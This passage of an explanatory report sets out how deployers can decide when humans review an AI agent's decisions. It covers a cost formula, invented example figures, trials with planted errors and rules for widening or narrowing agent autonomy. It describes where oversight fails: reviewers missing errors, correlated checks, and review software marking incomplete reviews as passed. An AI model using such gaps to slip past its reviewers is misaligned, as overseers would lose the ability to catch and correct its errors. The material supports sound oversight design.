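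Setting limits and letting the agent run avoids this problem, because a missing credential blocks the agent at any hour. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro, a self-driving company, that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Nuro uses such runs for tasks with a measurable score, so the agent can check whether each attempt improves it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* adds that Codex can work without approvals inside a sandbox because the sandbox limits the damage.

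*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents can now serve every purpose of human code review and that requiring people to inspect routine changes is no longer worthwhile. It bases this on existing studies rather than a new experiment. Even if it is right about code, the assistant could misread the quarter without breaking any limit or failing any automatic test.

Settling decisions first works best when one answer determines many actions. By choosing the dates before the assistant starts, the owner avoids 180 wrong drafts. In the review process that Sun and colleagues designed, the agent asks about an unresolved choice with serious consequences before continuing any work that depends on it. The policy fails if the agent doesn't notice the choice, and it is less useful if the owner needs to see a draft before they know what they want.

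Logging decisions and reviewing them afterwards takes none of the owner's time before the agent acts. The reviewer can also see what happened, including the two letters that failed to arrive. This policy suits choices that are easy to correct, but it can't recall a letter that has been sent and can at best prevent the next mistake.

| Policy | Tasks it fits | In the customer-list task |
|---|---|---|
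| Approve every action | Few actions, each serious or hard to undo | Merging records with different names |
| Set limits and let the agent run | Contained work with a measurable goal | Searching for possible duplicates |
| Settle decisions first | A few choices that determine many actions | The quarter, customers in a dispute |
| Log and review afterwards | Frequent choices that are cheap to correct | The email template, while letters are drafts |

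Time limits can rule out some of these policies. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* compares a loan assessment that may take four hours with a network alarm that needs a response within five minutes. The lending agent only makes recommendations, while the network agent fixes minor faults itself and passes serious ones to a person. Most deployers will need a similar mix of automatic action and human review within a single task.

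### A rule for one decision

A deployer should have someone review a decision beforehand if:

$$q \times p \times L > c$$

This rule extends the earlier one for asking questions. As before, *p* is the chance that the agent chose wrongly and *L* is the resulting loss, but *c* is now the cost of the review. The rule adds *q*, the chance that the review catches the error, because a reviewer who looks at a finished proposal may miss it.

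Suppose that sending the larger firm's letters for the wrong quarter would cost ten hours of apologies and corrections. All the values in this table are invented, with costs in minutes:

| Decision | *p* | *L* | *q* | *c* | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter, on a short list | 0.3 | 600 | 0.6 | 1 | 108 | 107 |
| Email template, on a short list | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
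| Quarter, on a list of all twelve decisions | 0.3 | 600 | 0.2 | 1 | 36 | 35 |

The owner should review the quarter. The template isn't worth a minute of their time, so the system should only log it.

The last row assumes that showing all twelve decisions cuts the owner's chance of noticing the wrong quarter from 60% to 20%. Reviewing the quarter still saves time on average, but the expected saving falls by 72 minutes. To justify the longer list, reviewing the other eleven decisions would have to save at least that much in total, after subtracting the time spent reviewing them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about spreading a fixed amount of attention over more cases, although its author hasn't measured the effect.

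If the owner has time for only a few reviews, the firm should rank decisions by the net gain from reviewing them and start at the top. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives this ranking for systems that pass uncertain cases to a person, and leaves out any case where the net gain would be negative.

Its calculation also allows for reviewers who overturn correct choices. If *f* is the chance of that happening and *F* is the resulting loss, the rule becomes:

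$$q\,p\,L - f\,(1-p)\,F > c$$

With *f* at 5% and *F* at 600 minutes, the net gain for the quarter falls from 107 to 86 minutes. If the agent were wrong only 2% of the time, review would save 7 minutes on average but cause 29 minutes of new errors, so a careless reviewer can make a reliable agent's results worse.

The rule takes the length of the review as given, but the owner can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If finding an existing error takes *k* minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

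$$q = 1 - e^{-V/k}$$

A 60% chance after one minute implies *k* is about 1.1 minutes. Ignoring correction time, the best length for reviewing the quarter is then *k* × ln(*pL*/*k*), or about five and a half minutes. That would raise *q* to over 99% and the net gain to about 173 minutes. But this holds only if looking longer keeps helping. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, many people missed a defect because they ran the wrong kind of check, and more time on that check wouldn't have revealed it.

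### What the rule leaves out

The inputs are guesses. A baseline sample gives a rough value for *p*, such as the 30% of choices about the object that the small firm's owner would have made differently. *L* is harder to estimate. Two participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey described throwing away an agent's work, and one redid it, yet both gave the failure a low severity rating. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it did. The firm should therefore ask how many hours a mistake would take to correct, rather than how bad it would be.

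If the firm is unsure about *p*, it should choose a higher value. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses almost five times as much as one who overestimates it tenfold, provided that both still do some checking. Lijo also tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test used only one AI model, and people may react differently.

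The deployer also shouldn't use one value of *q* for every decision. If severe failures are harder to notice, as Mittal and colleagues' participants expected, an average catch rate overstates how often reviewers catch them.

Errors can also be correlated. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if they do so independently, but still only 60% if they miss the same errors. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) warns that deployers can't assume independence when one agent checks another, and suggests measuring how often their errors coincide. Errors within one agent's work can be correlated too. The assistant made the same error in all 180 letters, so *L* has to cover the whole batch.

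Review causes longer delays when reviewers are busy. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI output and also repairs the errors it missed. All else equal, waiting time grows in proportion to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the team's capacity in use. That factor is 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. In the model, an overloaded team minimises its total costs by checking less, although missed errors then come back as more work. A minute of review may therefore add much more delay at the end of a quarter than on a quiet day.

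The owner's estimate of *L* may include only the firm's time and leave out harm to people outside the firm. For example, a customer who receives no renewal letter might lose a service they depend on. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that it is hard to assign responsibility for such harm without a record of how the action came about. They also exclude decisions that the law reserves for people, which need a person whatever the result of the calculation.

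Expected values also don't distinguish frequent small losses from rare disasters. Suppose the assistant has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the only copy of the customer database, a loss of 20,000 minutes. With *q* at 0.6, review would save 12 minutes on average. It would save the same for a mistake that wastes 100 minutes and happens one time in five. The firm could absorb the smaller mistake every week, but might not survive the loss of its database. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore adds a second test, which lets the agent proceed only if the probability of a loss above a set size is also below a fixed limit. For actions that nobody can undo, a permission scope that blocks them is better still.

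### A trial before deployment

A trial can replace some of these guesses with measurements. The larger firm could run 40 past tasks on a copy of its systems with email switched off. Before each run, someone removes facts that the agent needs and writes down the correct answers. Some of the removed facts should be of kinds whose absence has never caused the firm trouble, or the trial will test only problems it already knows about. A different person reviews the results without knowing which facts were removed.

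The firm assigns 20 tasks at random to a screen that shows every decision the system detects, and 20 to a screen that shows only decisions that pass the rule. Suppose each group contains 50 planted gaps, and the agent fills 20 of them wrongly. These results are invented:

| Measure | Every decision shown | Only decisions that pass the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planted decisions surfaced | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
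| Surfaced items that mattered | 48 of 240 (20%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Agent's errors caught | 6 of 20 (30%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Review time per task | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Tasks abandoned | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

A decision counts as surfaced if it reaches the reviewer as a question, a flag or an item on the screen. It counts as mattering if the owner, given plenty of time to think, says that a different choice would have changed the result in a way they care about. A task counts as abandoned if the reviewer gave up or did the work by hand. Without a count of abandoned tasks, an arrangement could look safe because the agent never finished anything.

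The full list showed the reviewer more decisions, but the reviewer caught fewer errors with it. Reviewing the full list took 240 minutes, or 40 minutes for each error caught, while the short list took 80 minutes, or about 7 per error. This measure of minutes per error adapts Lijo's break-even cost, which is the loss per error at which a way of working stops being worthwhile. If a typical error loses the firm 20 minutes, only the short list is worth using.

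The firm should also find out why each error was missed. Suppose five of the nine errors missed with the short list never reached the screen, and the reviewer saw the other four and accepted them. The firm then needs better detection for the first five, such as a new rule in the harness or a question the agent must always ask, and a clearer display for the other four.

These results don't show which screen catches more errors. The difference of 25 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −5 to 55, and the real uncertainty is larger because, as in the baseline sample, errors cluster within tasks. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026), one company's model reviewed the work of another's, and 8 of 20 reviews produced an important finding. That estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from 19% to 64%. A trial of this size can identify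 a screen that almost never works, but choosing between two reasonable ones takes more tasks.

Xu and Chen also found that the review software had accepted a pass from a reviewer that received only part of the material, and had counted a review as complete even though the reviewing program had exited with an error. The firm should cause such failures on purpose and check that the system reports the review as incomplete.

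The trial will probably overstate *q*, because reviewers see far more errors than usual and know they are being tested. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends adding known errors to the normal stream of approvals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The harness must remove each planted error before it can take effect. For errors drawn from past work, the report suggests first taking ample time to establish the right answer, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

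They also propose a test for reviewing decisions afterwards. Someone picks finished tasks and asks reviewers to work out what happened, why, what evidence the agent used and where a person could have stepped in. If the accountant can't do this from the log, the firm shouldn't rely on such reviews.

### When to widen or narrow the agent's freedom

A deployer can stop reviewing one kind of decision once its error rate is too low for review to be worthwhile. By the simple rule, that happens when *p* falls below *c*/(*qL*). Suppose that approving a merge of two records with the same name and email address takes 20 seconds, a wrong merge wastes an hour, and *q* is 0.6. The threshold is then about 0.9%.

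Showing that the error rate is below that level takes many checks. If every checked case is correct, the number needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, a standard result that Lijo applies to AI drafts. For the merges, that means about 320 careful checks. Ordinary approvals don't count toward this total, because an owner who catches only 60% of errors could approve hundreds of merges without noticing several bad ones.

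The threshold for the quarter is below 0.3%, so the firm would need more than 1,000 correct choices to show that the agent meets it. The firm will never collect that many, so it should rely on the dates in its knowledge scope instead.

Users of Claude Code tend to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience, but that doesn't show how often the agent makes errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a more cautious sequence for software that reads financial documents. The software first runs without affecting anything, then a person checks its important output, then it handles a few low-risk items alone, and finally it works independently within a defined scope. Lonkar hasn't tested this sequence, but the firm could follow it for one kind of decision at a time.

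After a firm widens the range of decisions an agent can make on its own, it should still check a random sample of them, since otherwise it won't know if the error rate rises. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions to people so that they keep the skill to judge the agent's work.

The firm should narrow the agent's freedom after a serious error, or when reviewers start to miss more of the planted errors. It should do the same when it changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the rule that selects decisions for review. Lonkar treats each such change as a new version that must requalify. If reviewers can't keep up, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the work, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. Reviewers also need authority to stop the agent, withdraw its access and reverse its changes.

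A firm needs much less evidence to narrow what the assistant may decide alone than to widen it. If the assistant wrongly merges two business partners, the firm can respond that afternoon by requiring approval for every merge. Reviewing 130 merges at 20 seconds each takes about 43 minutes, less than the hour it takes to repair one bad merge.
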